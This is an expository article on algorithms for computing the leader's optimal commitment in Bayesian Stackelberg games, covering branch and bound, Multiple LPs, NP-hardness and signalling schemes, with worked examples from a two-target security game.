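# Branch-and-Bound and Quality-Bounded Search for Leader Strategies in Bayesian Stackelberg Games

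## What is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, and what must the leader compute?

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and a second player, the follower, observes it and chooses the response that maximizes its own payoff. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934, and economists first used it to study the advantage of moving first in markets with few firms. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower has one of several types, each with its own preferences. The leader does not know which type it faces, only the probability of each. The leader must compute the strategy that maximizes its expected payoff, given that every type will respond in its own interest.

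Much of the interest in computing such strategies comes from security. An airport has fewer patrols than places to protect, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before acting, so a fixed routine would show him where to strike. The defender therefore randomises, and must choose the probabilities. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, mention two early deployments: checkpoints and canine units at Los Angeles International Airport, and the assignment of US federal air marshals to flights. The types represent different kinds of attacker. In an example from Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011), *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, a single police force may face both local thieves and terrorists, who value the same targets differently. Uncertainty about types makes the leader's problem NP-hard, which is why the literature consists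 largely of search methods.

### Why it pays to commit

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which each player has two actions. The leader picks the row and the follower picks the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

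Suppose the players choose at the same time. The leader gets one more from a than from b whatever the follower does, so it plays a. The follower foresees this and plays c. Neither player gains by deviating alone from (a, c), so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is the game's only one, and it gives the leader a payoff of 2.

Now suppose the leader commits to b and the follower sees this. The follower's best reply is d, which gives it 2 where c would give 0, and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better by randomising. If it plays a and b with probability 1/2 each, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it still chooses d, and the leader averages 3.5. More generally, if the leader plays b with probability y, the follower expects 1 − y from c and 2y from d, so d is a best reply as long as y is at least 1/3. The leader's expected payoff is then 4 − y, which is highest at y = 1/3,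 where it equals 11/3, or about 3.67.

The commitment has to be binding because, once the follower has chosen d, the leader would get 4 by playing a for certain, and a follower who expected that switch would go back to c. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) make the same point in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* with another small game, where a leader who resists the temptation to deviate gets 4, compared with 2 in the Nash equilibrium.

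The advantage extends beyond these examples. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a pair of actions at random, tells each player only its own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk give a short proof. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy two sets of constraints, one that removes the leader's incentive to disobey and one that removes the follower's. A leader who has committed needs only the follower's set, and dropping constraints can never lower a maximum. This argument lets the leader commit to a broader kind of strategy that also sends the follower a signal. They show that in a two-player game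 the best such commitment gives the leader no more than the best ordinary mixed strategy, so the result holds for mixed strategies too.

### Types, best responses and equilibrium

The general game has N leader actions, J follower actions and S follower types. Type s occurs with probability p_s and has payoff matrices R_s and C_s. When the leader plays i and a follower of type s plays j, the leader receives R_s(i, j) and the follower receives C_s(i, j). The leader knows the probabilities of the types but not the type itself when it commits to x = (x_1, …, x_N), where x_i is the probability of playing action i. Chance then picks the type, and the follower, who knows its own type and has observed x, responds.

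A best response of type s is an action with the highest expected payoff against x. Only single actions matter here. With x fixed, a follower who mixes several actions earns an average of what they pay, and the best of them pays at least that much. The follower's behaviour therefore comes down to a list j = (j_1, …, j_S) with one action for each type, which is an assignment. Given a commitment and an assignment, the leader's expected utility is

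```
u(x, j) = Σ_s p_s Σ_i x_i R_s(i, j_s)
```

The inner sum averages over the leader's own randomisation and the outer sum over the types.

The usual solution concept is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Jain and colleagues define it by three conditions. The leader's commitment maximises its expected utility, every type plays a best response, and a type with several best responses picks the one that is best for the leader. Together these give the leader's problem:

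```
maximise    u(x, j)   over x and j
subject to  Σ_i x_i C_s(i, j_s) ≥ Σ_i x_i C_s(i, k)   for every type s and action k
            Σ_i x_i = 1,   x_i ≥ 0 for every i
```

The maximisation includes the assignment j, although the leader can only influence the follower's choice. The constraints in the second line allow an assignment only when paired with a commitment that makes it a best response for every type.

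*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) describes the set of commitments x against which a given action is a best response for a given type. Each comparison between two follower actions is a linear inequality in x, so this set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The commitments that induce a whole assignment of actions to the S types form the intersection of S such regions, one per type. If the intersection is empty, no commitment can make all those actions best responses, and the assignment is infeasible. Within an intersection, every type's response stays fixed and the leader's utility is linear in x. The utility can jump only at a border, where some type's best response changes.

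### A game with two targets

Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, use an example small enough to solve by hand. The leader is a defender with one guard and two targets, and the follower is an attacker who picks one target. The attacker is type 1 with probability 0.84 and type 2 with probability 0.16. As before, the leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

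| Type 1 (0.84) | Attack Target 1 | Attack Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard Target 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Guard Target 2** | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

| Type 2 (0.16) | Attack Target 1 | Attack Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard Target 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard Target 2** | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

The defender earns 1 if the guard is at the attacked target, 0 if the attacker finds Target 1 unguarded, and −1 if he finds Target 2 unguarded. The attacker types differ only in their payoff for a successful attack on Target 2, which is 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. In this example the defender's payoffs are the same against both types, but the general definition allows them to differ.

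Let x1 and x2 be the probabilities of guarding Target 1 and Target 2, with x1 + x2 = 1. Yin and Tambe write the constraint as x1 + x2 ≤ 1, but the solution they print fits only the equality. Under the inequality, the leader could set both probabilities to zero. Every expected payoff in their formulas would then be zero, so every type would be indifferent between the targets, and an assignment they mark as infeasible would become feasible.

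Given the equality, x1 alone describes the commitment. Both types get 1 − 2·x1 from attacking Target 1. Type 1 gets x1 − 1 from attacking Target 2, and type 2 gets 2·x1 − 1. Type 1 therefore attacks Target 1 when x1 is at most 2/3, and type 2 does so when x1 is at most 1/2. The defender gets x1 from an attack on Target 1 and 1 − 2·x1 from an attack on Target 2.

The defender's expected utility as a function of x1 has three pieces. Up to x1 = 1/2, both types attack Target 1 and the utility is x1, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Just past 1/2, type 2 switches to Target 2, and the defender's utility against that type falls from 0.5 to about 0. Type 2 appears 16 per cent of the time, so the expected utility drops by 0.08, to 0.42. It then rises along 0.16 + 0.52·x1 to 0.5067 at x1 = 2/3. Beyond 2/3, type 1 also switches to Target 2. The expected utility drops to about −0.33, then decreases along 1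 − 2·x1 to −1 at x1 = 1.

The best commitment is thus to guard Target 1 two-thirds of the time, even though losing Target 2 would hurt the defender more. The defender gains when the attacker strikes a guarded target, and a type 1 attacker will keep choosing Target 1 as long as the probability that it is guarded is at most 2/3. The defender accepts that type 2 will attack Target 2 because type 2 is rare. Both pure strategies do much worse, with a payoff of −1 for always guarding Target 1 and 0 for always guarding Target 2.

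### Ties

At x1 = 2/3, a type 1 attacker is indifferent between Targets 1 and 2. The defender gets 0.5067 if he chooses Target 1 and −0.33 if he chooses Target 2. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and the weak version breaks them against the leader.

The favourable rule is needed mathematically because an optimal commitment may not exist without it. If type 1 broke ties against the defender, the defender could get as close to 0.5067 as it liked by choosing x1 just below 2/3, but could never reach that value. With the rule, the defender attains it at x1 = 2/3. The rule is also reasonable in practice, because the leader can usually induce the response it wants with only a small loss in payoff. At x1 = 0.66, type 1 strictly prefers Target 1, and the defender still gets 0.503. This is possible because the desired responses are optimal for the follower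 types over the whole interval from 1/2 to 2/3, so the defender can move slightly inside it. If the region has no interior, the defender cannot do this.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept this defence of the leader's value but show that it does not extend to the recommended strategy. They call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. They fix the follower's payoffs, draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, and prove that with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either pure or mixed and unstable. The leader's loss from the other best response is usually not trivial. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability of a mixed optimum whose loss is at most Δ shrinks in proportion to Δ/W.

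Their theorem concerns a single follower type, but the two-target game behaves the same way. If the attacker breaks the tie at x1 = 2/3 against the defender, the defender's utility falls by 0.84. Lowering x1 to 0.66 removes the tie, but the defender is still at risk, because a type 1 attacker who wrongly chose Target 2 would lose only 0.02 of his own payoff and would reduce the defender's utility to −0.32. At x1 = 0.6, he would lose 0.2 by making the same mistake, and the defender's utility against attackers who respond correctly would be 0.472. A defender who doubts that attackers will respond correctly may well prefer x1 = 0.6. The algorithms for exact equilibria nonetheless assume that ties break in the leader's favour, so their optimal values are best read as limits that a cautious leader can approach.

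### Turning many types into one

An old device in game theory removes the types altogether. The Harsanyi transformation, after John Harsanyi's work of the late 1960s on games with incomplete information, replaces the S types with a single follower who chooses a whole assignment at once, before learning which type it will be. Its payoff for an assignment is the average of the types' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and the leader's payoff is the same kind of average:

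```
R(i, j) = Σ_s p_s R_s(i, j_s)
C(i, j) = Σ_s p_s C_s(i, j_s)
```

In the two-target game, an assignment is a pair of targets, with type 1's target listed first. The transformed game has the same two rows but four columns.

| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard Target 1** | 1, −1 | 0.68, −0.68 | −0.68, −0.16 | −1, 0.16 |
| **Guard Target 2** | 0, 1 | 0.16, 0.68 | 0.84, −0.68 | 1, −1 |

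For example, the entry in the first row is 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−1) = 0.68 because the guard catches type 1 at Target 1 and misses type 2 at Target 2. Mixing the two rows gives 0.68·x1 + 0.16·(1 − x1) in that column, which simplifies to 0.16 + 0.52·x1, the expression for the middle piece.

The transformation does not change the leader's optimal strategy, as Paruchuri and colleagues prove in their 2008 paper. The combined follower's payoff is a sum with one term per type, and each term depends on that type's action but not on the other types' actions. The sum is therefore largest exactly when every type maximizes its own payoff. However, the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of types. Two types with two actions each give four columns, and S types with J actions each give J^S.

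### One linear program for each assignment

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the first general method for computing the leader's best mixed commitment, later known as Multiple LPs. A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, and commercial software routinely handles very large ones.

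The leader's problem as a whole is not a linear program, because the utility u(x, j) changes form whenever a type switches actions. Conitzer and Sandholm's idea is to divide it up. Fix the assignment j and keep only the commitments that make it a best response for every type. What remains is linear in x:

```
maximise    Σ_s p_s Σ_i x_i R_s(i, j_s)   over x only
subject to  Σ_i x_i C_s(i, j_s) ≥ Σ_i x_i C_s(i, k)   for every type s and action k
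            Σ_i x_i = 1,   x_i ≥ 0 for every i
```

The method solves this program once for every assignment and keeps the commitment with the highest value. Some programs have no solution because their assignments are infeasible, but at least one always has a solution, since each type has a best response to every commitment. With one follower type there are J programs, and the leader's problem is easy.

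The two-target game needs four programs. The constraints in each reduce to an interval for x1.

| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Allowed x1 | Leader's utility | Best x1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 0 to 1/2 | x1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.16 + 0.52·x1 | 2/3 | 0.5067 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | none | none | none | infeasible |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 − 2·x1 | 2/3 | −0.33 |

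The third assignment is infeasible because it would need x1 to be both at least 2/3 and at most 1/2. Type 2 values Target 2 more than type 1 does, so no way of guarding the targets sends type 1 there and keeps type 2 away. The optimum is the largest of the remaining values, 0.5067. In all three feasible programs, the best x1 is at an end of the allowed interval, because a linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner. Ties are common at the optimum because most corners lie on a border where some type is indifferent.

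The method's weakness is that it must solve J^S programs. Ten types with five actions each require 9,765,625, as Jain and colleagues point out. At one millisecond per program, solving them all would take 2.7 hours, and with fifteen types it would take almost a year. In the 2008 experiments of Paruchuri and colleagues, a patrol chose routes past a few houses and each robber type chose a house to rob. With two houses, Multiple LPs needed about 1,000 seconds for fourteen types. Within the 30-minute limit for each run, it could handle at most seven types with three houses and five types with four houses.

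### Searching without visiting every assignment

The assignments can be arranged in a tree. The root leaves every type's action open. Each level below it fixes the action of one more type, so an internal node is a partial assignment and a leaf is a full one, with its own linear program. The Multiple LPs method visits all the leaves. Branch and bound is a general technique for skipping most of them.

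Branch-and-bound keeps a lower bound on the optimum, which is the value of the best commitment found so far. Each node also has an upper bound that no leaf beneath it can exceed. If a node's upper bound is no higher than the current lower bound, the search discards that branch, because nothing in it can improve on the best commitment found.

Upper bounds usually come from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some others, so its maximum is at least as high as the original's. For a partial assignment, one crude relaxation keeps the best-response constraints of the types that already have an action and lets the leader choose the other types' actions. At the root of the two-target game, this gives a bound of 1, because the defender could guard Target 1 all the time and order both types to attack it. If type 1 attacks Target 1, x1 can be at most 2/3, and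 the bound is 0.667, because the leader can send type 2 there too. If type 1 attacks Target 2, x1 must be at least 2/3, and the bound is 0.84 × (−1/3) + 0.16 × 2/3, or −0.173.

A search would start with the more promising branch, where type 1 attacks Target 1, and solve its two leaves, which give 0.5 and 0.5067. The larger value becomes the lower bound. The other branch can yield at most −0.173, so the search discards it without solving its leaves, and 0.5067 is proven optimal. In a game this small, computing the bounds takes about as much work as solving the two linear programs they avoid. With ten types and five actions, discarding one node on the first level removes 1,953,125 leaves.

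The same two numbers allow a search to stop early with a guarantee. If the search had stopped after the first leaf, with the commitment x1 = 1/2 and a value of 0.5, the highest upper bound still open would have been 0.667, so the optimum could be at most 0.167 higher. A commitment with such a guarantee is a quality-bounded solution. Its true error here is only 0.0067, but finding that out would require searching further. The quality of the guarantee depends as much on tight upper bounds as on good commitments.

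Standard software applies branch and bound to a broader class of problems called mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). These are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, and they are NP-hard in general. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can represent a choice, such as whether type 2 attacks Target 1. DOBSS, the method in the 2008 paper by Paruchuri and colleagues, uses such variables to put the entire Bayesian game into one MILP.

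Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the first branch-and-bound algorithm for MILPs in 1960, and according to *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023) it is still the only approach for MILPs of no special form. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) describes the steps. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. If the relaxation's solution has whole numbers wherever they are required, the problem is solved. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise the solver picks a variable that should be whole but has a fractional value, say 0.4 for a 0-or-1 choice, and creates two subproblems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. Both subproblems exclude the fractional solution,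 and at least one still contains the true optimum. The solver then treats each subproblem the same way.

Textbooks and solvers often state branch and bound for minimisation, as Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues (2024) do in their survey, *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*. Relaxations then give lower bounds and solutions already found give upper bounds, the reverse of maximisation. The solver stops when the two bounds meet, when no subproblem remains, or when time runs out. Practical solvers also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any whole-number solution, and use heuristics to look for good solutions early. Scavuzzo and colleagues report that the choice of branching variable has a critical effect on running time and matters more than the order in which the solver visits open nodes.

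## Why does uncertainty about the follower's type make the problem hard?

With one follower type, the leader can solve the problem in polynomial time by solving J linear programs. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard with several follower types. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven.

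The problem is not hard when the leader has several types and the follower only one, because a set of linear programs still solves it, as Xu, Freeman and colleagues (2016) recall in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. The leader chooses a mixed strategy for each of its own types, but there is still just one follower with J possible responses. With several follower types, the leader must use a single commitment x against all of them. Changing x to get the desired action from one type may lead another type to respond in a way that is worse for the leader, so the leader has to decide which types to draw toward favorable actions.

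### Turning a graph into a game

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) shows how hard that decision can be with a reduction from maximum independent set, the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph such that no two share an edge. The reduction turns any graph with n vertices into a Bayesian Stackelberg game with one leader action and one follower type for each vertex. All types are equally likely, and each has two actions, A and B. The leader gets 1 if the follower plays A and 0 if it plays B.

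The follower's payoffs encode the edges. For the type that belongs to vertex v, action A pays n if the leader plays v and 0 otherwise. Action B pays 1, or 1 + n² if the leader plays a neighbour of v. Type v is therefore willing to play A when

```
n · x_v ≥ 1 + n² · (total probability of v's neighbours)
```

The right side is at least 1, so type v plays A only if x_v is at least 1/n. Suppose two neighbours v and w both played A. Then x_w would be at least 1/n, so the right side of v's condition would be at least 1 + n, but the left side is at most n. The types that play A therefore form an independent set. Conversely, given an independent set of size k, the leader can play each of its vertices with probability 1/k. For those types the left side is n/k, which is at least 1, and the right side is 1, so they all play A. The leader's best expected utility is the size of the largest independent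 set divided by n.

The smallest interesting case is a path of three vertices, with vertex 2 joined to 1 and 3. The table gives the follower's payoffs.

| Leader plays | Type 1: A | Type 1: B | Type 2: A | Type 2: B | Type 3: A | Type 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

If the leader plays actions 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each, types 1 and 3 expect 1.5 from A and 1 from B, so they play A. Type 2 expects 0 from A and 10 from B, so it plays B. The leader earns 2/3, and no commitment earns more, because {1, 3} is the largest independent set.

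The hard games are thus simple in most respects. Two follower actions are enough, the types are equally likely, and the leader's payoff depends only on the follower's action. Once x is fixed, finding every type's response is trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in working out which types can play A at the same time. The problem is hard only when both the number of types and the number of leader actions grow. With a fixed number of types, the number of assignments, J^S, is polynomial in J, so solving one linear program per assignment takes polynomial time. The problem is also easy with a fixed number of leader actions, for a geometric reason explained below.

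### How well can a fast algorithm approximate?

In the worst case, it is hard to find not only the optimal commitment but also one that guarantees a fixed share of the optimum. An algorithm achieves a factor f if its commitment always earns at least 1/f of the optimum. Letchford and colleagues assume that the leader's payoffs are non-negative, so that this ratio is meaningful. They prove that for every constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of S^(1−ε) unless P = NP, even if the follower has only two actions. With ε = 1/2, for example, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time guarantee of 1/√S of the optimum.

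The proof uses the same reduction. David Zuckerman showed that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−ε) unless P = NP. The game has one type per vertex, and the leader's utility is proportional to the number of vertices in the set, so the same bound applies to the game with S in place of n.

The error in a quality-bounded search is usually a difference, like the 0.167 in the two-target example. The theorem does not directly cover differences, but the reduction does when combined with a 1997 result of Johan Håstad. Håstad considered logical formulas whose clauses each contain three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. He proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some setting of the variables satisfies every clause from formulas in which no setting satisfies more than a fraction slightly above 7/8.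 A standard construction turns a formula with m clauses into a graph with 3m vertices, one for each literal in each clause. It joins the three literals of a clause to one another and each literal to every occurrence of its negation. The size of the largest independent set then equals the maximum number of clauses that one setting can satisfy.

In the corresponding game, the leader's optimum is 1/3 for formulas of the first kind and at most slightly more than 7/24 for the others, a gap of about 1/24, or 0.042. An algorithm that always came within 0.04 of the optimum could distinguish the two kinds of formula, so guaranteeing that accuracy is NP-hard when the leader's payoffs range from 0 to 1. Allowing a small error can save much time on particular games, but the worst case remains exponential.

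### The best commitment against a single type

A simple algorithm achieves a factor of S, nearly the best that the theorem allows. Let V_s be the most the leader could earn if it knew it faced type s. Computing V_s and the commitment that attains it takes J linear programs. The leader picks the type with the highest p_s V_s and uses the commitment that is best against that type alone.

The proof takes two steps. No commitment can earn more than V_s against type s, so

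```
optimum ≤ Σ_s p_s V_s ≤ S · max_s p_s V_s
```

The chosen commitment earns p_s V_s from the chosen type and, because payoffs are non-negative, at least 0 from all the others, so its total is at least 1/S of the optimum. Letchford and colleagues give a slightly different version. They pick a type at random and show that the expected utility is at least 1/S of the optimum, then remove the randomness by evaluating the S candidate commitments against the whole population of types and keeping the best. With 50 types and five follower actions, this takes 250 linear programs.

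In some games the method loses a factor of S. If the graph in the reduction has no edges, the leader can play every vertex with probability 1/n. Every type is then indifferent between A and B and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader earns 1. A leader who plans for type v alone may always play v, which is optimal against type v, but every other type then plays B and the leader earns 1/n.

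The method does much better in the two-target game. Against type 1 alone, the defender's best commitment is x1 = 2/3, with a value of 2/3, and against type 2 alone it is x1 = 1/2, with a value of 1/2. Type 1 is far more likely, so the method picks x1 = 2/3, which happens to be the overall optimum with a value of 0.5067. The guarantee is weak here, though. The defender's payoffs go down to −1, so the guarantee applies only after adding 1 to all of them. That raises the optimum to 1.5067, and the method is guaranteed half of this, 0.753, which is −0.247 on the original scale. The defender can do better than that by always guarding Target 2, which earns 0. This kind of guarantee is weak in games where the leader can suffer large losses, as is common in security.

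### Hardness when ties go against the leader

The favourable tie-breaking rule is not essential to these results. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) studies games in which one leader faces many followers at once. Each follower's payoff depends only on its own action and the leader's, and the leader's payoff is a sum with one term per follower. Such a game is equivalent to a Bayesian game in which each follower becomes a type, so results for one hold for the other.

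De Nittis and colleagues prove that the leader's problem is Poly-APX-complete. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor polynomial in the size of the input, and that it is as hard to approximate as any other optimisation problem with this property. To show that such an algorithm exists, they use the best commitment against a single follower, which gives the same 1/S guarantee. To show hardness, they reduce from the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. This is the independent set problem on the graph with edges and non-edges exchanged, and their payoffs are almost the same as those above.

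What is new is that the followers never need to break a tie. If a clique contains k of the n vertices and k is less than n, the relevant followers expect n/k from the desired action and 1 from the other, so they strictly prefer the desired one. The only exception is a graph in which every pair of vertices is joined, which an algorithm can check for separately. The hardness therefore holds even for followers who break ties against the leader. The 2009 reduction already covers leaders whose payoffs do not depend on the follower's type, since the leader gets 1 for A and 0 for B against every type, although De Nittis and colleagues present their result as the first for such leaders.

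The exact algorithm for unfavourable ties goes through every assignment, so the exponent limits the size of the games it can solve in practice. On random games with a limit of two hours each, it could handle 65 actions per player with two followers, but only four actions with nine followers.

### Most assignments are infeasible

In 2012, Yin and Tambe put the limit of earlier methods at about 50 types with five actions per player. Such a game has J^S = 5^50, or about 8.9 × 10^34, assignments, which is far too many to check one by one. These methods could still reach that size partly because hardly any of the assignments are feasible.

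For each type and each pair of follower actions, the commitments that make the type indifferent between the two actions form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane. There are J(J − 1)/2 pairs of actions and S types, so there are at most

```
m = S · J(J − 1)/2
```

hyperplanes. They cut the set of commitments into regions, and each region belongs to a single assignment because no type's best response changes inside it. The number of regions therefore limits the number of feasible assignments.

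In the two-target game, the set of commitments is a line segment and the hyperplanes are the points x1 = 1/2 and x1 = 2/3. These points divide the segment into three intervals, so only three of the four assignments are feasible. With the same two targets and 50 types, at most 50 points would divide the segment, and at most 51 of the 2^50 (about 10^15) assignments would be feasible. The defender could find the optimum by checking each interval.

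More leader actions add dimensions. The probabilities in x must sum to 1, so N leader actions give a space with N − 1 dimensions. A standard result in geometry says that m hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most

```
C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)
```

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. For fixed d, this grows no faster than m^d. With S = 50 and J = 5, there are 500 hyperplanes, and the limit depends on N as follows.

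| Leader actions N | Regions at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 501 |
| 3 | 125,251 |
| 5 | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 5.1 × 10^18 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^34 |

With five leader actions, at most one assignment in about 3 × 10^25 is feasible. The number of feasible assignments is likely to be lower still, because a hyperplane between two actions makes no difference where the type prefers a third. With 21 leader actions, this upper bound exceeds the total number of assignments and gives no information. This fits the reduction, where the number of leader actions grows with the number of types.

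The argument assumes that the payoffs are in general position, meaning that the only ties are those that would survive any small change in the payoffs. If two actions always gave each type the same payoff, then wherever both were best responses for every type, each type could be assigned either one, and 2^S assignments would share one region. A solver can avoid this by keeping, for each type, only the tied action that is better for the leader.

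Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, build on this count with an algorithm that lists every feasible assignment. They treat the feasible assignments as nodes in a network and link two if they differ in the action of just one type. They prove that the network is connected, so a search that starts from any feasible assignment and keeps moving to neighbours finds them all. Solving one linear program per assignment then gives the optimum, and the total time is polynomial for a fixed number of leader actions. The result extends to several followers, each with its own types, and the number of feasible assignments still grows only polynomially with the number of followers.

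Enumeration is still impractical, because solving one linear program for each of 2.6 billion regions would take 30 days at one millisecond each. But a search that detects infeasible partial assignments early can discard almost the entire tree before computing any bounds.

The problem can also have fewer dimensions than the number of leader actions suggests. A defender with three guards and ten targets has 120 ways to place them, but in the basic security game the payoffs depend only on the probability that each target has a guard. These ten probabilities sum to 3, which leaves nine dimensions instead of 119. Personnat and colleagues note that their results hold for any bounded convex set of leader strategies on which payoffs are linear, and the set of coverage probabilities meets these conditions.

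### Sending each type its own signal

Changing the rules of the game can remove the hardness. Xu and colleagues let the leader commit to a mixed strategy and a signalling scheme, a rule for telling the follower something about the action drawn from that strategy. The leader draws its action, learns the follower's type, and sends a signal that may depend on both. The follower, who knows the rule, updates its beliefs about the leader's action and responds.

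J signals per type are enough, because two signals that lead a type to the same action can be merged without changing what it does. Each signal then amounts to a recommendation to play a certain action. Let q_s(i, j) be the probability that the leader plays i and recommends j when it faces type s. The leader's problem becomes

```
maximise    Σ_s p_s Σ_i Σ_j q_s(i, j) R_s(i, j)   over x and q
subject to  Σ_j q_s(i, j) = x_i   for every type s and leader action i
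            Σ_i q_s(i, j) C_s(i, j) ≥ Σ_i q_s(i, j) C_s(i, k)   for every s, j and k
            Σ_i x_i = 1,   q_s(i, j) ≥ 0
```

The first constraint requires the same mixed strategy x against every type. The next ensures that a type that hears recommendation j wants to follow it. The program is linear, and for N = 5, J = 5 and S = 50 it has only 1,255 variables. In the original problem, each type responded to x with a single action, and the leader had to choose one of J^S combinations of responses. With signals, the leader can divide x among several recommendations, separately for each type, and no longer has to choose one combination. The leader can still make any ordinary commitment by always sending each type a single recommendation, so the program's value is never below the ordinary optimum.

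In the two-target game, signals raise the defender's utility from 0.5067 to 0.56. The defender still guards Target 1 two-thirds of the time. It tells type 1 nothing, and type 1 attacks Target 1 as before. For type 2 it uses this rule:

| Guard is at | Probability | Recommendation to type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1/3 | Attack Target 1 |
| Target 1 | 1/3 | Attack Target 2 |
| Target 2 | 1/3 | Attack Target 1 |

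When type 2 is told to attack Target 1, the guard is equally likely to be at either target, so type 2 is indifferent and complies. When it is told to attack Target 2, it knows that Target 2 is unguarded. The defender reveals the guard's position a third of the time but draws type 2 to Target 1 the rest of the time, which raises the defender's average payoff against type 2 from −1/3 to 0.

The result depends on the leader's ability to signal to each type separately. If every type receives the same signal, the leader gains nothing from signaling and the problem stays NP-hard. Each signal gives all the types the same belief about the leader's action, and the leader could instead have committed to the mixed strategy that matches the belief that is best for it. The leader can send separate signals if it learns the follower's type after acting, or if the type determines where the follower is. Xu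 and colleagues give the example of a rail network in which each type of fare evader starts from a different station and hears only the announcements made there.

A leader who cannot identify the follower's type might ask the follower to report it. The follower may lie, because the signals meant for another type can be more informative. In the two-target game, type 1 expects −1/3 if it reports truthfully and 0 if it poses as type 2. Xu and colleagues add constraints that make truthful reporting optimal for every type, and show that the problem still reduces to a linear program of polynomial size. The leader's utility then lies between the ordinary optimum and the value with known types. In the two-target game it equals the ordinary optimum, 0.5067, so signaling does not help a defender who has to rely on the attacker's report.

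Signals help more in an example from the same paper. A firm wants to keep a start-up out of its market by assigning a research team to one of two products. The start-up specialises in the first product with probability 0.55 and in the second with probability 0.45. Without signals, the firm can deter only one type and succeeds 55 per cent of the time. With signals, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time if it can observe the type, and 78 per cent of the time with the policy that Xu and colleagues give for self-reported types. They print 0.875 and 0.773 for these policies, but those figures correspond to equally likely types.

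If the leader's and follower's payoffs are exactly opposed for every type, signals don't help the leader, because any information helps the follower and hurts the leader. The linear program therefore also gives the ordinary optimum in these zero-sum games, so they are easy to solve even with many types. In random games with ten actions per player and five types, Xu and colleagues found that signals helped the leader most when the payoffs were partly opposed. Signals helped less when the two players' payoffs were independent, since ordinary commitment already worked well there.

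### Why security games are hard again

The linear program has polynomial size if the game lists every leader action explicitly. In a security game, however, a leader action is a placement of all the guards, and 20 guards and 100 targets allow about 5 × 10^20 placements. The solver can often work with coverage probabilities instead if there are no signals, but these are not enough when the defender signals to several types. Two types' signalling schemes may each be compatible with the same coverage probabilities but require the guards' positions to be correlated in different ways, and the defender has only one distribution over placements.

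Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in this setting is NP-hard, whether the defender observes the types or has to rely on reports. This holds even if the guards are identical and can go anywhere, the defender's payoffs do not depend on the type, and each type is interested in at most four targets. A type is not interested in a target if it would rather attack some other target that is certainly guarded than attack this one when it is certainly unguarded.

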